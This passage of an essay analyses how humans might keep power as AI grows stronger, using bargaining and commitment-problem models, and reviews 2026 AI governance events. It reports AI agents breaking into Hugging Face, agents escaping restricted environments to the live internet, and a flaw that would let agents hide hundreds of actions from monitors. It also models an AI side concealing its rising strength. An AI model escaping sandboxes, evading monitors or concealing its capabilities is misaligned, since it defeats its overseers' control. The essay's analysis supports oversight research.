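The study is limited because it covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation separately, and relies on AI models that made mistakes when they assessed the conversations. Among conversations that users rated, the share of problematic ones rose during 2025, but this may partly reflect changes in who used Claude or who left ratings.

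The research also concerns people's private lives more than their institutions. A man who lets Claude write his love letters hasn't changed how his city is run. But private and institutional uses can overlap, since the researchers note that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. For the electricity board, the useful lesson is that staff liking their AI adviser is weak evidence that it is helping the city. The board would learn more by checking how many of twenty old forecasts from the adviser came true.

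### Who gets the strongest models

An institution can choose a strong AI negotiator only if someone will supply it. In 2026, the people running AI companies were already deciding who could use which models, and for what.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. According to the company's announcement, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.

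This caution was reasonable, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a hospital or ministry that has done nothing wrong and isn't among the testers has to defend its network with a weaker tool than the testers have, and it has no vote on who gets to be one. Duvenaud worried that governments would withhold the best AI from citizens, but here a private company decided who got access, and a government agency could be among those excluded.

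A dispute over the programming tool Cursor shows how quickly access to AI models can come into question and how it can be restored. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies. In August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

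Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", as reported in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). But he said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. Anthropic, a rival supplier, promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could have partly avoided the cutoff by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, though this wouldn't have worked for features such as autocomplete and background agents.

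OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to the French technology site Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the two companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

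OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. Clubic reports guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. If these are right, Cursor kept its access partly because its new owner had things OpenAI wanted. A mid-sized city might have much less to offer.

People made every decision in this dispute. OpenAI's managers threatened to withdraw the models, and SpaceX's managers negotiated. The case is direct evidence that one institution's choices can depend on another's permission, but it is no evidence that AI factions exist or would exclude anyone. The remedies it illustrates, such as a contract with a notice period and a rival supplier with spare capacity, should work for a city as well as for a software company, as long as the supplier is run by people who respect contracts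 and want customers.

The electricity board could ask for similar terms, but it would want a longer notice period than Cursor's. Eleven weeks is very little time to replace the software that plans a city's power supply, especially if the period ends in November.

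## Whether the power humans hold now can be made to last

A notice period protects a city only while a court can make the supplier honour it. Most of what people might ask of AI companies, or of AI systems themselves, has the same weakness. People own nearly everything today and hold the public offices and the weapons, so they are well placed to win generous promises. But whoever makes those promises might later be strong enough to ignore them. Assadi raised this commitment problem as an obstacle to deals between AI factions. It also threatens deals between AI factions and people, since people would be the ones losing power.

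### Why a bargain can fail when both sides want it

War is destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason states sometimes fight anyway, James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that a state that is growing stronger can't commit to keeping its demands modest. Its neighbour may attack now rather than give in later, when fighting would be even worse for it.

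In Fearon's model, war can break out even when each side knows the other's strength and motives and would like to avoid the costs of fighting. The declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" rather than a later attack. Likewise, an AI faction could offer the electricity board slightly worse terms every year without ever threatening it, and the board would sign them.

Fearon's main example is the summer of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but no one could have held it to that. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to gamble, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

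*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that the race significantly raises the risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. Those states' governments can at least talk to each other. A bargain between people and future AI systems is harder because most of the systems that would have to keep it don't exist yet. Their developers can make promises for them, but may not control them when the promises have to be kept.

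### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. People and an AI side are dividing a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a region's economy. Both sides value each year's prize at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 in total. A conflict would permanently destroy 20 percent of it, leaving the winner with 8. People would have a 70 percent chance of winning a conflict this year, but only a 10 percent chance from next year onwards.

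If people act now, perhaps by trying to shut the systems down, they can expect 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

If people wait, the AI side can give them at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, they could expect only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from a conflict, so the AI side has no reason to offer them more. That 0.8 is worth 0.72 today because it comes a year later. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.72, and even giving people the whole prize this year cannot make up the difference.

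That calculation follows Fearon and assumes that the stronger side dictates the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a looser limit that counts only what the stronger side could secure by force and treats its promise to hand over the rest as believable. Next year the AI side could expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from a conflict, which leaves 2.8 for people. Waiting would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52, still well below 5.6.

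| What happens | Value to people | Value to the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| People act now | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| People wait, and the AI side dictates later terms | at most 1.72 | at least 8.28 |
| People wait, and get all that the AI side couldn't take by force | at most 3.52 | at least 6.48 |
| A binding agreement gives people 56 percent a year | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A binding agreement gives people 66 percent a year | 6.6 | 3.4 |

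A binding agreement that guaranteed people a share would solve the problem. If they received 56 percent each year, they would do as well as by acting now, and the AI side would get 4.4 instead of the 2.4 it could expect from a conflict. Any human share between 56 and 76 percent would leave both sides better off than fighting.

Next year the AI side could expect 7.2 from breaking a 56 percent agreement and only 4.4 from keeping it. A guarantee therefore has to either impose a penalty of at least 2.8 on the AI side for a breach or keep people's chance of winning a conflict from falling below 45 percent. If that chance stayed at 45 percent or higher, the AI side could expect no more than 4.4 from a conflict, and the agreement would hold without an outside enforcer.

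People could also accept a guarantee that might fail. Suppose it promises 70 percent a year, and any failure would come right after the first year. It is worth 7 if it holds and 1.42 if it fails, so people should prefer it to acting now only if they are at least about 75 percent sure it will hold.

The example probably makes conflict look more attractive than it is. It treats people as a single player and assumes that somebody knows the odds. If people's chance of winning were already down to 20 percent, acting now would be worth 1.6, and they might do better to wait. If the AI systems wanted what people want, there would be nothing to fight over. The AI side would have a reason to hide how quickly it was gaining, so people who thought their chance would fall only from 70 to 65 percent could rationally wait and then find that it had fallen to 10.

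### Why the speed of the change matters

Powell shows that one condition underlies several apparently different causes of war. Bargaining fails when power shifts, within one round of bargaining, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, a conflict destroys a fifth of the prize, so they would save 2. What the AI side can secure by force rises from 2.4 this year to 7.2 next year, or 6.48 in today's terms. That rise of about 4 is twice what the two sides would save by not fighting.

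The result is very different if people's chance of winning falls more slowly, by 5 percentage points a year, from 70 percent to 10 percent over twelve years. The AI side could then keep the peace by giving people a share of each year's prize, without asking them to believe a promise about the next year's. That share would have to be 92 percent in the first year, 48 percent in the twelfth and 8 percent in every year after that. People would never gain by fighting, even as their share fell.

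A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But Powell, discussing a later model of Fearon's, explains that such bargaining breaks down only when one concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. If each concession matters only a little, the rising side can keep its demands just small enough that the other side would rather concede than fight. With a fifth of the prize at risk, a single concession would have to move the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

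That is close to a formal version of gradual disempowerment. An electricity board that would never vote to hand the whole grid to AI systems at once might hand over billing this year, maintenance next year and the control room after that.

### Why elites gave other people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich elites in some nineteenth-century European countries gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution. In their account, a promise of money wouldn't have been enough to prevent one, and extending the vote was a way to make the promise last.

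In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, when they are organised or the state is weak. The elite could offer generous payments in such a year, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed, so they may revolt while they can. If the elite gives them the vote instead, the poor will set taxes in quiet years too. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," said Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831.

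Surprisingly, the model implies that the poor are less likely to get the vote if they can threaten revolution often, because the elite then has to keep paying them, which makes its promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. According to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the model's first proposition, so the general idea is safer to rely on than the exact threshold.

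Other historians put more weight on changing values, rivalry within the elite or the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably played some part, especially in extending the vote to women. The vote may also have reduced inequality less than the model predicts. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later concluded in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013) that democracy can either reduce inequality or increase it.

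The model's most doubtful assumption for this purpose is that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. France introduced votes for all men in 1849, removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Where the vote did last, the new voters were also the country's workers and soldiers, so an elite that tried to withdraw the vote would have faced them again.

The owners of AI companies could be in the elite's position long before any AI system was. They might offer everyone else a yearly payment while voters could still tax or break up the companies. Citizens would be right to ask for a say in setting the payment as well. But if AI later did the work and the policing, citizens could not threaten anyone again, and their say would need some other protection.

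### Ownership stakes

People could ask for shares now instead of payments later. A government might take a stake in every large AI company and pay its citizens the dividends, or citizens might hold the shares themselves. If a city owned 56 percent of the firm that runs its grid, it would get an income it didn't have to negotiate every year, and it could vote to replace the managers.

Shareholders' power depends on someone making managers pay dividends and obey shareholder votes. Today courts do this, backed by the police. If AI systems came to staff both, human shareholders would have to rely on AI systems that stood to gain by ignoring them. They would have some protection if AI factions owned shares under the same rules and feared that breaking those rules would put their own property at risk.

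The city could also lose its share lawfully, as many of Europe's landowners did. Suppose the managers start a second company, equally large, in which the city has no stake. The city's 56 percent of the first company would then be 28 percent of the two combined, half of what people needed in the example. To last, the city's stake would have to cover companies that don't exist yet, and each new legislature would have to keep that coverage in place.

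Public and private stakes face different risks. A government could sell a public fund or keep the dividends. It would be harder to take shares from millions of private owners at once, but some of them would sell in a bad year and lose their votes. Holding some of each seems sensible, although it would not change who commands the police.

### Offices that only people may hold

A country could require its judges, ministers and generals to be human. Some of these offices control the means of force. A dividend leaves people's later odds at 10 percent, but human command of the army and the power switches might keep those odds closer to the 45 percent at which an agreement holds by itself.

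An officeholder keeps power only if she can refuse a recommendation and others act on her refusal. A general who gets one recommended strike and ninety seconds to approve it is ratifying the planning system's decision. Her refusal has an effect only if her subordinates obey her rather than the system. Human subordinates can choose to obey her, but an automated army might ignore her, as Christiano warned.

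Human judges, like the electricity board's spare negotiators, would need regular practice to stay competent, and the government would have to pay for it even in years when it looked like a waste of money.

### AI trained to obey the law

Shares and offices both need somebody strong enough to enforce them against AI systems. Developers could instead try to train the systems to obey the law even when they would gain by breaking it. If this worked, the AI side would keep to a 56 percent agreement even though a conflict would bring it more, and people wouldn't have to match its strength. In principle, this is the most promising of the proposed guarantees.

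It is also the hardest to check. People would need confidence that the training had worked and that its effects would last through copying, retraining and untested situations. In the example, they had to be about 75 percent sure of a guarantee worth 70 percent a year. Developers whose agents broke into Hugging Face during a test would find it hard to provide that much confidence.

Even AI systems that obeyed the law perfectly would protect people only as well as the law does. A system that would never steal from a pensioner might still help its owner lobby for lower pensions. Constitutions deal with a similar danger by making some laws harder to change than others, and developers could likewise train AI systems to treat some laws as fixed. Someone would have to choose those laws, probably under pressure from the companies doing the training.

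A government can order the developers in its territory to do all this, at least while it is stronger than they are, but it can't order a rival country to. If one developer trained a powerful system that had no respect for law, the law-abiding systems would have to restrain it, and they might succeed if there were enough of them. People would then depend on an AI police force, and whoever gave it orders would be very powerful.

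### Limits on the pace of development

People would enforce limits on the pace of AI development when their own power is greatest. Governments could, for instance, cap the computing power used for a single model or require a gap between generations. In the example, spreading the decline over twelve years removed the reason to fight. It would also give people time to test training methods and settle who owns what.

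The side that is growing stronger may have reasons to accept a limit. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, if that persuades its neighbours not to attack. European powers used to let a rival gain something whenever they gained territory themselves, which they called "compensation". An AI company might accept a cap for the same reason, if it expected a ban without one.

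But in the example, a slower decline still left people with 8 percent. To keep 56 percent, they would need a ceiling that stopped AI systems from ever pushing people's odds below 45 percent. Nobody knows how to measure such odds. The ceiling would also have to be enforced for as long as it mattered, and evading it would become easier as chips got cheaper. Governments could probably agree on a slowdown more easily than on a ceiling, but a slowdown would mostly give people time to set up other guarantees.

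### Monitoring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues, and later Moon and Boudreaux, proposed ways to track how much influence people still have. These measurements would help people notice that a guarantee was failing, but they can't make anyone keep it. In Powell's models, both sides have complete information and the bargain still fails. Better information can even make conflict more likely. Powell observes that during 1939 Britain became more certain that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, which made war more likely.

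Monitoring would be more effective if a bad result had automatic consequences. The city's charter might require the grid's staff to run it by hand for two days every year. If they failed, the board could not sign new automation contracts until they passed. A court could easily enforce that rule in the first few years, when a failed test would mean some retraining, but after twenty years without a successful test, enforcing it might black out the city.

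Monitors also need access, and someone must be required to act on what they find. METR and Redwood Research did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

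### Pauses that held

The events of 2026 are a test of how much control people have while they still hold nearly all the power. If companies and governments can't restrain AI development now, they are unlikely to do so when they have less power.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route the agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

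OpenAI made this choice freely, and it held until the company decided the danger had passed. Nobody outside the company had to agree, and no AI system prevented it. The choice also lost the company little ground. If AI abilities doubled every four months, stopping for eleven days would put a company about 6 percent behind a rival that kept going.

Other decisions that summer involved greater sacrifices. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a product while rivals launch theirs is better evidence of control than a short break in training.

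Anthropic acted too, saying in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. All of these measures followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies, and each company could act without the others.

### Promises that rivals made harder to keep

Companies have found it much harder to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

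Anthropic rewrote its promise after finding that keeping it might mean falling behind other companies. This was a commitment problem among people, and it arose before AI systems were strong enough to cause one themselves. The summer's pauses show that Anthropic could still stop particular activities. But a promise that lapses when a rival is close offers the least protection in a tight race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

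Employees can also try to restrain their companies, as with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter isn't binding, so its force comes from the chance that its signers will leave or refuse to work. That chance should worry managers less as AI does more of the research.

In September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In the terms of the worked example, a company that breaks it loses some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, and how much that loss matters may change greatly from year to year.

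Illinois has put audits into law, which gives them the state's authority. In the European Union, the AI Act also lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. This gives the rules a clearer enforcer than any voluntary accord has, for as long as companies need European customers. In July 2026, however, the Union postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay doesn't prove that companies forced it, and being able to revise laws gives a parliament more agency. But anyone relying on a law for decades has to allow for such revisions.

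### Washington and Beijing

Limits on the pace of AI would be much easier to keep if the United States and China both accepted them. In September their leaders agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and the White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

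The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the aims were for the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

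Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In a speech at the regional summit there, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports.

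The most concrete result is an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent on 20 November, that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. The agreement in effect reserves one of a state's most important offices for people. But Bessent didn't explain how either government would check the other's command systems or what counts as "major", and the wording would allow a person to approve a plan she can't evaluate.

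Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments may have been able to agree because an alert channel and a rule about human approval put neither side at much of a disadvantage in the race. A limit on how fast each could develop AI would put either side at a serious disadvantage if the other cheated, and neither government has offered one.

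These decisions were limited by the fear that other people might build stronger systems or sell more of them. This is partly encouraging, because people can inspect one another's data centres and understand one another's motives. But governments and companies that can't restrain themselves when competing with other people would probably find it harder to restrain much stronger AI systems.

### Whether to restrict AI early

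People who want rapid AI adoption think early restrictions could make a country lose the influence it hopes to protect. China was a much smaller force in the world in 1900 than in 1500, and a country that missed an AI boom might decline as far within decades. The loss might also be hard to reverse. Sub-Saharan Africa was richer per person than China in 1960, but China later built up networks of firms and skills that other countries can't copy simply by adopting better policies.

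How serious this worry is depends on how much a country's restrictions slow its AI industry relative to its rival's. Suppose two countries start with AI industries of equal size and one grows by 30 percent a year. If the other restricts its industry to 10 percent growth, it will have 16 percent of their combined total after ten years. If its rules slow growth by only 2 percentage points, to 28 percent, it will have 46 percent. The worry is therefore a strong argument against a broad ban in one country, but a weak one against modest rules or limits that both countries keep.

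People who want early restrictions worry that a country will lose the ability to restrict anything if it waits. Suppose the city's grid has 400 engineers and needs 200 to run it by hand. A tenth of the engineers leave each year, and the city stops replacing them because the operators' AI does the work well. In the seventh year the number falls below 200. From then on, even if the AI hasn't improved, the board can't dismiss the operators without a blackout, although nobody voted to give up that power.

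Both groups worry about losing bargaining power, but they disagree about where it comes from. Those in a hurry think it comes from having a large share of the AI economy, so that other countries and AI firms have to deal with you. Those who favour restrictions think it comes from being able to do without AI if the terms become intolerable. A country needs some of each, because a government that can't refuse its AI industry's demands gains little from the industry's size, while one that can refuse any terms may still be too poor to have much influence abroad.

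Many precautions that preserve people's ability to take back control would hardly slow growth. The city could keep 200 engineers in practice without limiting how fast its data centres expanded. It would have to start before the seventh year, because after that it would have to rebuild a skilled workforce with few people left to teach it.
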